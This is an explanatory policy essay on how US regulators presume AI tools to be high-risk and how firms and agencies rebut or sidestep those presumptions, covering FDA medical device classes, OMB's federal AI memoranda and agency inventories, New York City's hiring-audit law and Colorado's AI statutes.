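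Nearly all of these devices avoided automatic class III by claiming equivalence. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, or 96%, came through the 510(k) route. About three-quarters were for radiology. For devices authorised up to 2023, IntuitionLabs puts the shares at 96.7% for 510(k), 2.9% for De Novo and 0.4% for premarket approval.

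A few De Novo decisions opened the way for many of these products. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites software that detects lesions during a colonoscopy and software that helps to diagnose suspected cancers on scans. A category can be much wider than the product that created it. The first AI product for digital pathology helped pathologists to find prostate cancer, but its category covers software that describes the "presence, location, and characteristics of areas of the image". A company whose program reads breast tissue could try to enter the same category, although tests on prostate tissue are little evidence of how well a program reads breast tissue. A wider category lets more products benefit from one rebuttal, but makes the original evidence less informative about each of them.

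Estimates of how much clinical testing the devices had depend on what counts as a test. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices authorised by August 2024. According to public documents, 505 of them (56%) had a clinical performance study and 218 had none. The information was missing for the other 180. Lunde looked for registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start, and could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to one. Only 3 of the 1,357 had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

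These counts are compatible, because a company can test a program on stored scans without following any patients. Such a test can show whether the program finds tumours that doctors later confirmed, but not whether radiologists act on its warnings or whether finding more tumours helps patients live longer. Doctors have also used many conventional scanners without that evidence, but a program that tells them where to look may change their decisions more directly.

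The FDA also partly addresses the problem of AI products that change after release. A maker can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application, describing the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, those updates do not need a new submission. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. The plan makes it harder for a maker to describe a major change as routine, because the FDA has agreed beforehand on what counts as routine.

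### What the recall studies found

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices. Of these recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it, after adjustment for specialty, type of company and year of clearance.

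Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simple counts. Companies had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. But the gap narrowed when a statistical model accounted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and both estimates were very uncertain. Hardware mattered more, with companies having recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

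Both studies therefore suggest that untested devices fail more often, but neither shows that a missing study is the cause. Recalls are also an incomplete measure of harm. A program that misses a few more tumours than it should may never be recalled, because each radiologist sees only some of the misses. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The study suggests that investors may have pressed these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that these companies are larger, so they have more customers to notice faults and more staff to investigate them.

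Lee and colleagues propose that clearances could expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. This would avoid the main weakness of accelerated approval for drugs, where a maker can keep selling while its trial runs late. A device maker whose data were late would have to stop selling, and the FDA wouldn't have to prove anything to make it stop.

### Software outside the classes

Some health software has no class because it is not legally a device. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software from the definition of a device, two of which give advice about health. One encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The other, called clinical decision support, gives recommendations to health professionals and lets them check the reasons for themselves. This exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so radiology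 programs remain devices.

A maker whose software fits an exclusion has no presumption to rebut. The maker can usually decide for itself that the exclusion applies, and the FDA may never look at the product unless someone complains.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both kinds of product. It did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The 2022 guidance generally treated software that gives a doctor a single recommendation as a device, since a doctor may simply accept a single answer but has to choose from a list. Under one of the changes, the FDA will ease enforcement for some of these products (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026).

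Under the old approach, if only one treatment made medical sense, a company could add an implausible second option so that the output counted as a list. The new policy removes that incentive, but it also frees from enforcement some products whose recommendations doctors may follow without checking. The policy is more like a waiver than a rebuttal, because the software may still legally be a device and the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the requirements. A later commissioner could reverse that choice.

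The guidance on wellness products also eases oversight of some products that measure the body, such as wearables that estimate blood pressure. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, and Whoop replied that the feature was for wellness. Under the new policy, such a feature can fall outside the FDA's oversight if the maker makes only wellness claims and meets the other conditions. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the revisions add some flexibility without rewriting the earlier policies.

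How a product is regulated can depend heavily on how the company describes it. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to check that their claims, labels and marketing focus on general wellness and avoid specific diseases. A company that follows this advice may be honest, and a healthy runner who uses its band to check their blood pressure out of curiosity runs little risk if the reading is wrong. But whatever the label says, someone with high blood pressure may buy the same band and skip a tablet because the number looks fine.

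### Chatbots for wellbeing

The law firm Foley & Lardner describes the two 2026 guidance documents as addressing AI chatbots, among other products, although Gonzalez and Newberger point out that neither document mentions artificial intelligence specifically. A chatbot for relaxation or better sleep can be a wellness product. If its maker advertises it as a treatment for depression, it becomes a device, and it counts as a new type of device unless the maker can find a predicate among older mental-health programs.

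A few words of advertising can therefore move a chatbot from no review to the strictest class. A stricter default for devices gives companies more reason to stay outside the definition, and the cost of complying may deter those most willing to be tested. In June 2025 Woebot Health shut down its therapy chatbot, which had several years of published research behind it. The company's founder attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. People can still discuss their depression with general-purpose chatbots whose makers do not claim that they treat it.

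The authorisation records contain little information about what these products do. AuntMinnie reports that the FDA had authorised no AI devices under a psychiatry or behavioural health panel by the end of 2025. But the FDA has no separate psychiatry panel and usually classifies such devices under neurology, so that figure doesn't prove there were none. The whole list includes no generative AI, which is stronger evidence that today's wellbeing chatbots have not been authorised as medical devices.

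In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA 2026), asking for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Rules based on that paper would apply to a wellbeing chatbot only if the FDA considered it a device. The agency does not have to accept the maker's description, as it has shown with sellers who mark weight-loss drugs "for research use only". It could look at whether the maker designs exercises for people with depression, or pays for advertisements that appear when someone searches for a therapist. The maker would have more trouble explaining away those choices than changing a label.

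## US federal agencies: AI uses presumed high-impact

Since 2024, a White House rule has presumed that certain government uses of AI need extra safeguards. To rebut the presumption for a particular use, a federal agency only has to persuade its own officials, whereas a company that wants its device in a lower class has to persuade the FDA. Agencies must also publish lists of their AI uses, so outsiders can see for which uses agencies rebutted the presumption and sometimes why. These lists are probably the most direct evidence so far on whether presuming higher risk changes how organisations use AI or only how they describe it.

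### The rule and the ways out of it

The current rule is M-25-21, a memorandum titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Russell Vought sent it to all agencies on 3 April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, people's civil rights, health or access to a job. It lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, assessing asylum seekers, deciding who gets benefits and hiring federal staff.

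Suppose an agency buys a tool that ranks applicants for a food inspector job, and uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. Hiring is on the list, so the agency has to follow seven "minimum practices". It must test the tool before using it and write an assessment of its likely effects, to be reviewed by a colleague who did not help develop the tool. It must monitor the tool, train the staff who use it and ensure that people oversee it. Where appropriate, it must also let rejected applicants appeal to a person, and let users and the public comment. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place for every high-impact use, and had to stop any use for which they could not.

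To rebut the presumption, an official writes to the agency's chief AI officer that the tool does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse that decision at any time. If the tool is still considered high-impact, the chief AI officer can waive a required practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A pilot is exempt from the required practices if it is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it. Where possible, people must be able to decline to take part in the pilot.

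A waiver is harder to get than a rebuttal, although it excuses the agency from less. The chief AI officer has to decide on each waiver personally after a risk assessment of that system, report it to OMB within 30 days, and certify it again every year. A rebuttal removes all seven practices and needs only a written notice from an "appropriate agency official". An agency that finds one practice inconvenient therefore has a reason to argue that the tool isn't high-impact rather than seek a waiver.

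### What changed from the 2024 version

M-25-21 replaced a memorandum by Vought's predecessor, Young (2024), *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Vought merged the earlier memorandum's separate classes for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one.

Accounts of the change differ. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) says coverage moved from uses that "control or significantly influence" an outcome to uses that are the "principal basis" for one. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, find that the set of AI systems covered stayed largely the same. Friedler helped write the policies behind the 2024 memorandum, so she has no obvious reason to play down the difference.

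The disagreement comes from a change in the presumption between the two texts. Both define the class in nearly the same way, by whether the output is "a principal basis" for a decision. In 2024, the presumption applied to any listed use that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, so a tool that strongly influenced hiring was in the class until someone showed that it was not a principal basis for the decision. The 2025 presumption is much narrower because its list covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision.

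Read literally, the new trigger gives the presumption little effect. The presumption applies only after an agency concludes that its tool is a principal basis for a decision, which is the question agencies most often dispute. An agency could also decide that a tool never triggered the presumption and notify no one. However, the memorandum elsewhere requires a written notice for any use "in these categories", and some agencies have sent such notices for tools that they say are not a principal basis, so the broader reading still partly holds.

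| Part of the presumption | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed use that controls or significantly influences an outcome | A listed use that is a principal basis for a decision or action |
| Duty that follows | Minimum practices, with extra ones for rights-impacting AI | Seven minimum practices |
| Test for rebuttal | The use does not meet the definition | The same |
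| Who decides on the rebuttal | The chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Who checks that decision | OMB receives a report within 30 days, and the agency certifies the decision every year | The chief AI officer can reverse it, and OMB can ask to see it |

Under both versions, agencies must publish a summary of each decision. But the 2025 version lets a more junior official rebut the presumption, without the risk assessment that the 2024 version required. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) also describes the new standard for waivers as more permissive, but the grounds for a waiver are worded identically in both memoranda.

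Friedler and Selbst point out that the list also no longer includes elections or a wide range of educational uses. A category for decisions about adoption, child protection and custody is gone as well. A use that is no longer on the list can still be high-impact if it meets the definition, but the agency has to recognize that on its own. Agencies also no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision or let them choose a human alternative.

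OMB had already narrowed the trigger once. The draft that OMB (2023) published for comment applied the presumption to listed uses that "control or meaningfully influence" an outcome. Some commenters objected that OMB's definitions would cover harmless tools, and the final version replaced "meaningfully" with "significantly". Others wanted an exhaustive list instead of a definition with presumptions. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that no list could cover every use across the government, and that the risk of a use depends heavily on its context.

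Canada classifies government AI by risk score rather than by presumption. According to Friedler and Selbst, a department answers a questionnaire about the system, and the answers produce a score that planned safeguards can lower. The highest-scoring systems need approval from the Treasury Board, OMB's Canadian counterpart. Scoring avoids arguments about whether a presumption has been rebutted, but a department that wants a lower score can choose milder answers.

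### What agencies reported

For 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses, 69% more than the year before. According to Brookings, they classed 445 of these, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In 2024, they had classed 351 uses, or 16.5%, as rights- or safety-impacting.

Roughly a third of that fall comes from NASA's new entries rather than from how agencies judge risk. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mostly because it had begun to include research projects, and that only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the high-impact share in 2025 would be about 14%.

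Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not". These make up 20% of the 555 uses in the two groups, but that figure is too low as an estimate of how often agencies rebutted the presumption, for two reasons. The 445 can include uses that are on no list and that agencies judged high-impact under the definition alone. And tools that an agency decided never triggered the presumption appear among the ordinary uses. Other gaps could move the figure either way. The Commerce Department left the risk category out of its list, the General Services Administration doesn't sort its uses by risk, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to withhold some uses from the public.

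Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses between 2024 and 2025 by agency and name. Agencies had put 207 of these in a strict class in 2024, and kept 175 of them (85%) there in 2025. The other 32 lost the designation, and 8 uses gained it, including some for healthcare billing and diagnosis. So agencies did not reclassify their uses wholesale, even though the new administration wanted faster adoption and had made the presumption easier to rebut.

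However, the matched uses may be the least likely to show relabelling. Of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024, 144 have no match in 2025. Agencies may have retired many of these, but matching by name misses any tool that an agency renamed, and renaming is one way to relabel it.

Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded tools include machine learning that triages threats for FBI field offices. Agencies could already have made the "principal basis" argument in 2024, because the definition contained the same phrase, so the wording does not explain why they made it for these tools only later. They may have changed the tools, corrected labels that had been too cautious, or taken advantage of a rebuttal that no longer required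 a risk assessment.

The memorandum's wording is less lenient toward agencies than it may seem, because an output only has to be "a" principal basis for a decision, and one decision can have several. If an FBI officer reads a tip closely because software ranked it as urgent, both the tip and the ranking may be principal bases for what the officer does next. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at Brookings, nevertheless told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". Friedler told FedScoop that it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She suggested that asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all would be much easier.

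Her question would work well as a trigger for the presumption, because an agency can answer it without judging how much weight its staff give to the software. But it would be too broad to define high-impact uses, since it would also cover a search engine that finds a case file. The 2024 memorandum had a better design, which paired a broad trigger with a narrower definition that an agency could use to rebut the presumption.

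Keeping a tool in the high-impact class did not guarantee safeguards either. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk management. A blank field doesn't prove that an agency skipped a test, and most agencies published their lists in or after January 2026, before the deadline for the required practices. Even so, agencies left out risk information far more often than they removed tools from the class, and an agency that can leave out the information has little need to remove the tool.

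### Child-welfare tools at the health department

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed nearly 450 AI uses for 2025 and classed two as high-impact. The share classed as high-impact was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. Neither of the two HHS uses was among the four that the department flagged in 2024.

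One of the four is a system from the software company Palantir, used in cases where border officials have separated children from their parents. The officials must send the department information about the parents, which arrives as free text and sometimes lacks required details. The system extracts the main facts and shows what is missing. In 2024 the department called this use safety-impacting. In 2025 it marked the use "presumed high-impact but determined not", reasoning that the system is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and is not a principal basis for a decision.

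That reason could well be right. Staff had been tracking the information by hand and inconsistently, so software that spots a missing detail may help a child. But if the software misreads a parent's name and nobody checks the original notice, staff could look for the wrong person. Whether the output is a principal basis for what staff do next depends on how often they check the notice, and the entry doesn't include that information.

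Another of the four was a tool for reports about the safety of children who had left the department's care. Hundreds of these reports arrive each day, too many for the staff to keep up with. The 2024 entry, "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions", included recommendations on which reports to read first. The 2025 list has a very similar entry, "Structuring Notice of Concern Data", whose description includes extracting facts and checking that forms are complete but not prioritizing reports. The department also marked this use as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

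If the department removed the ranking, the exit was justified, because the software no longer affects how long a child waits for help. If staff still receive a ranking under the new title, the department has relabelled the tool. The entries may also describe two different tools. FedScoop could not confirm that they describe the same one, and the department did not answer its questions.

The remaining two flagged uses involved scholarships for health workers. One would use generative AI to read applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". The department doesn't list either use as presumed high-impact, so it has given no reason for rebutting the presumption. It may have left them out because the 2025 list, unlike the 2024 list, doesn't include tools that determine eligibility for student aid. But the 2025 definition still covers access to education, and a human may never read an essay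 that gets a low first score. Both tools were still in development, so the department can reconsider before it uses them.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, questioned whether the department had applied the definition in good faith or had chosen an "opportunistic reading" to escape the safeguards. He added that the published reasons are only two sentences long. That makes the decisions hard to check, but it doesn't mean they are wrong. An agency can also have few high-impact uses because its projects are for research, as NASA said about its own list. NASA first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then decided after an assessment that they did not meet the criteria.

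Readers cannot tell from the public lists whether any particular reclassification was a mistake, because the lists give only the agency's description of each tool, and the test depends on what staff do with its output. To find out, someone would need to compare a sample of decisions with the software's recommendations and learn what else the officials had read. OMB doesn't ask for such records on its reporting form.

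### Before and after the deadline

Until the April 2026 deadline, an agency could leave a tool classified as high-impact with little consequence. After that, it had to follow the required risk management practices or stop using the tool. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports how agencies responded, although some of the 28 that FedScoop contacted did not reply.

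Veterans Affairs filled in all nine risk management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also changed four other uses from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired", so it no longer had to follow the risk management practices for them. If staff stopped using those four tools, the rule worked as OMB intended. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the standards.

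The Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. They were two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general AI assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a system for managing records. The new labels are plausible, although the timing looks suspicious. An assistant that drafts emails, or a system that files documents, will rarely be a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights or safety. The agencies may have been too cautious at first and seen no reason to correct the labels until the deadline made the high-impact label burdensome. The EPA described its changes as part of a routine review, while the Energy Department did not comment.

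Waivers were rare. The Energy Department used one for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had already classified the tool as not high-impact and shouldn't have needed a waiver. Confusion is a more likely explanation than dishonesty, because a dishonest agency would have had little reason to use a waiver it didn't need.

Other agencies missed the deadline. The EPA had not met all the requirements for its one remaining deployed high-impact use, and NASA had not completed the independent review of its only such use. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not published updates when FedScoop checked. Some of this may be due to a lack of staff. Langevin says some chief AI officers have a dedicated team, while others also have unrelated duties.

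Agencies that missed the deadline seem to have suffered little beyond bad publicity. Some public commenters on OMB's 2023 draft asked it to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that. There is also no set penalty for a weak rebuttal of the presumption.

Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department downgraded a facial recognition tool that immigration officers use to detect visa fraud, saying it works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. The department also downgraded an identity tool for travellers, but gave no reason and deleted the risk information it had previously published. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that "the file gets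 thinner" as soon as the department decides that a system carries less risk. The department also moved an airport screening tool into the high-impact class.

A tool that records and analyses licence plates had been operating since September 2025. In July the department listed it as a pilot, without explanation, and removed its risk information. The tool remained high-impact, so the change did not rebut the presumption. But pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, and the list does not show that the department had reduced the number of cameras or set an end date. If only the listing changed, this was relabelling by way of the pilot exemption.

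The department also retired two high-impact tools at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. One, Hurricane Score, had been used since 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while officials processed their cases. The other screened job applicants' résumés and had been in use only since January 2026. The deadline may have pushed the department to drop tools that it could not justify, which would be a benefit of the rule. Wirtschafter guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped as intended, in which case officials might have dropped it even without the deadline.

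### When a person's review counts

Agencies that rely on the "principal basis" argument often point out that a person makes the final decision. Until August 2026 they had little guidance on how much that person must do. Vought's memorandum states only that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

The Office of Personnel Management sets policy for federal hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), its director urges agencies to use more AI and explains in detail when they can rebut the presumption for hiring tools. The advice isn't binding and doesn't apply to private employers. The office consulted OMB, but OMB's memorandum prevails if it conflicts with the advice.

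Kupor's test for whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision is whether it "in fact supplies the justification for the decision". Suppose software summarises an application for a food inspector job and reports that the applicant lacks a required year of laboratory work. If an official reads the employment history in the application, compares it with the requirement and records which documents show the gap, that review justifies the rejection, and the summary is generally not a principal basis for it. If the official reads only the summary and clicks "approve", the software has supplied the justification, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

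The official's signature makes no difference in either case. A written explanation also makes no difference if it "merely restates the AI-generated rationale" without anyone checking it against the application. To rebut the presumption, an agency has to document the facts that show independent review. This reading is stricter than the two-sentence reasons in the 2025 lists suggest. European Union law has its own exemption for some tools that only do preparatory work for a human decision.

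Rankings are harder to fit into this test. Suppose 400 people apply for the inspector's job, the software ranks them, and an official carefully reads the top 20 applications before choosing 5 people to interview. The official's judgement justifies the choice among the 20. But the other 380 applicants lost their chance because of the ranking alone, so for them the software was a principal basis for the decision. Rebutting the presumption by reading applications would mean reading all 400. At ten minutes each, that would take about 67 hours and use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

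Kupor offers a shorter route for scores that can be traced to the agency's published criteria and the applicant's own answers. An official can review how the software reached each score, "including in summary form", and certify the result. This works well when the criteria are mechanical, such as two points for each year of experience, because the official can quickly confirm the sum. It works less well when software grades an essay for clear thinking, because the official can see which criterion and paragraph the score refers to but can't tell whether the score is fair without reading the essay. Kupor accepts that an agency must treat a score as high-impact if nobody can review its basis, and leaves agencies to decide how thorough the review has to be.

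Even a conscientious official may come to trust the software too much. The 2024 memorandum directed agencies to train staff against "automation bias", the tendency to favour a computer's suggestions and overlook contrary evidence. The 2025 version requires training but doesn't mention automation bias. An auditor can't learn much from how often officials agree with the software, because they would agree almost every time if the software were very accurate. A better test would be to insert a few summaries with deliberate mistakes, before any applicant could be affected, and count how many the officials catch. Kupor's model form gives agencies a reason to run such checks, because it commits them to reconsider a rebuttal if tests or audits show that the human review isn't working.

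Even when an agency rebuts the presumption that a hiring tool is high-impact, the memo still requires it to protect applicants' data, follow veterans' preference and disability law, keep auditable records, and let applicants it finds ineligible ask for reconsideration. The personnel office plans to include AI in its existing oversight of agencies' hiring. It could then compare an agency's account of its human review with the hiring files, which outsiders cannot do from the public lists.

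## New York City and Colorado: laws without a default to higher risk

Federal agencies have taken AI tools out of the high-impact class by arguing that a person makes the final decision. They might argue this even without the presumption, because any law that applies only to tools with enough influence over a decision gives users a reason to understate that influence. New York City and Colorado offer a comparison because both have passed such laws for private companies without presuming that any tool is high-risk.

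### New York City's test for hiring tools

Since July 2023, City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers in the city to have an independent bias audit from the past year for any "automated employment decision tool" they use to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

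The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5. But the employer has to publish that figure, and a rejected applicant could cite it in a discrimination case. The audits may differ in quality, because the rules let auditors decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

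The law applies only if the employer uses the software's output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, for example by a recruiter.

Suppose an employer ranks 400 applicants by giving equal weight to the software's score, years of experience and a professional certificate. New York City's law doesn't apply, because the score has no more weight than either of the other criteria. But if 300 of the applicants have the certificate and full marks for experience, the score alone determines which 20 of them get an interview. The employer might have chosen equal weights because it thinks them fair or because they avoid an audit, but the effect on the applicants is the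 same.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion", which is slightly too strong because the city can disagree and impose a fine. But an employer that decides it isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone or write down its reasons, so the city would first have to discover that the tool exists.

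The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could be fined $546,500. A fine that large would deter most employers if they expected the city to find the tool.

### What outsiders could find

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the documents the law requires. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Other researchers had counted only 19 published audits in the law's first six months, so the students probably didn't miss many.

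Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but Wright and colleagues warn that a missing posting doesn't prove a breach. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way the law doesn't cover. The rules also allow an employer to send the notice by mail or email, where a student browsing its website wouldn't see it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

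Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators have traditionally suspected discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues think employers' discretion may explain the good results. An employer can commission an audit, see a poor result and then decide that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to cover it. If so, readers can learn little from the published audits about the tools that most needed auditing.

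In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the department's enforcement "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DiNapoli's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the department had found one. That count alone doesn't show how many companies ignored the law and how many decided that it didn't apply to them.

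The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints are unlikely to fill this gap, because applicants learn about the tool from the employer's notice, and an employer that considers itself outside the law sends no notice. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the comptroller's auditors also criticised the department for doing little to look for breaches on its own initiative, and that the department has agreed to most of their recommendations. More inspections would help only if inspectors asked employers which software they use and how they weigh its output, instead of just checking what employers have posted.

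### Colorado's presumption in favour of the company

Colorado's first AI law contained a presumption, but it favoured the company. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to any AI system that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, an important decision about someone's job, loan, housing or similar matters. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and was capable of changing the outcome. This test was much broader than New York's, because a score that carries only a third of the weight in a hiring decision can easily change who gets an interview.

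The Act required developers and deployers of these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. An employer using a hiring tool, for example, also had to run a risk management programme, tell applicants about the tool, assess its impact every year, explain rejections and offer an appeal. If the attorney general sued an employer that had done all this, the court would presume that the employer had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the employer's own assessment had found a serious bias and that managers had done almost nothing about it.

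Unlike a default to higher risk, Colorado's presumption was based on what the company had done. It had no bearing on whether the tool was dangerous, since a careful company could still produce a harmful one. The wording was circular, because it protected a company that "complied with this section", and the section itself included the duty of reasonable care. The wording makes sense only if compliance meant carrying out the section's specific duties.

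A presumption of this kind could discourage relabelling, because an employer unsure whether its tool was a substantial factor might do the assessments anyway to protect itself in a lawsuit. But the presumption applied only when the attorney general sued. It didn't help an employer sued by a rejected applicant under ordinary discrimination law, and an assessment that recorded a bias might help the applicant.

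The Act also put the burden of proof on companies that claimed certain exemptions, such as one for systems that a federal agency had approved. But it didn't specify who had to prove whether a system met the definition of high-risk, and that definition gave companies the most useful ways to relabel their systems. An employer could argue that its tool performed only "a narrow procedural task", or that the tool's output was not a substantial factor in a decision. The attorney general, as the party asking the court for an order, would probably have had to prove that the tool was high-risk.

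No company had to test these arguments, because Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect. Legislators had postponed it from 1 February 2026 to 30 June. A federal lawsuit followed, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

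### The 2026 rewriting

The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains that it drops the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. It also drops the presumption of reasonable care, which has no purpose without that duty. Employers will still have to tell applicants about a covered tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, they will have to describe the part the tool played. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

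The law covers a tool whose output "materially influences" an important decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Several exclusions depend on how a company describes or sets up its product. The law does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid them. A provider can meet the condition on terms of use by adding a single sentence. Marketing and configuration are harder to deny, because an employer that sets up the chatbot to rank applicants has configured it for a hiring decision.

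Tools that only summarise information for a person to read are also outside the law. A firm might therefore try to avoid the law by replacing a score of 82 out of 100 with a summary that calls the applicant a "strong match". But the exclusion for summaries used in decision-making doesn't apply if the system also produces a score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. Under rules the state proposed in August 2026, an inference would include any opinion or characterisation, so "strong match" would count.

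Those proposed rules would also create a presumption against the company. The new law lets the attorney general write presumptions about when a tool materially influences a decision, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offers two versions with the same trigger. Both presume that an output such as a score or ranking influenced a decision if the output concerned the person in question, the decision-maker saw it or received information it had screened, and the outcome was consistent with it.

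| | Presumption in the 2024 Act | Presumption proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company carried out the duties in the Act | The output reached or screened information for the decision-maker, and the outcome was consistent with it |
| What the court presumes | The company took reasonable care | The output materially influenced the decision |
| Who has to rebut it | The attorney general | The company |
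| Example of a rebuttal | The company knew of a bias and ignored it | A qualified person studied the full application and relied mainly on that |

The two versions differ in how easily a company can rebut the presumption. Under the stricter version, the company must show that the software's output had only a trifling effect. A recruiter could show this by recording a judgement before opening the software's score. Under the looser version, the output may have had a real effect if other information played a significantly larger role. The company would point to a recruiter who reviewed that information, understood it and had authority to decide.

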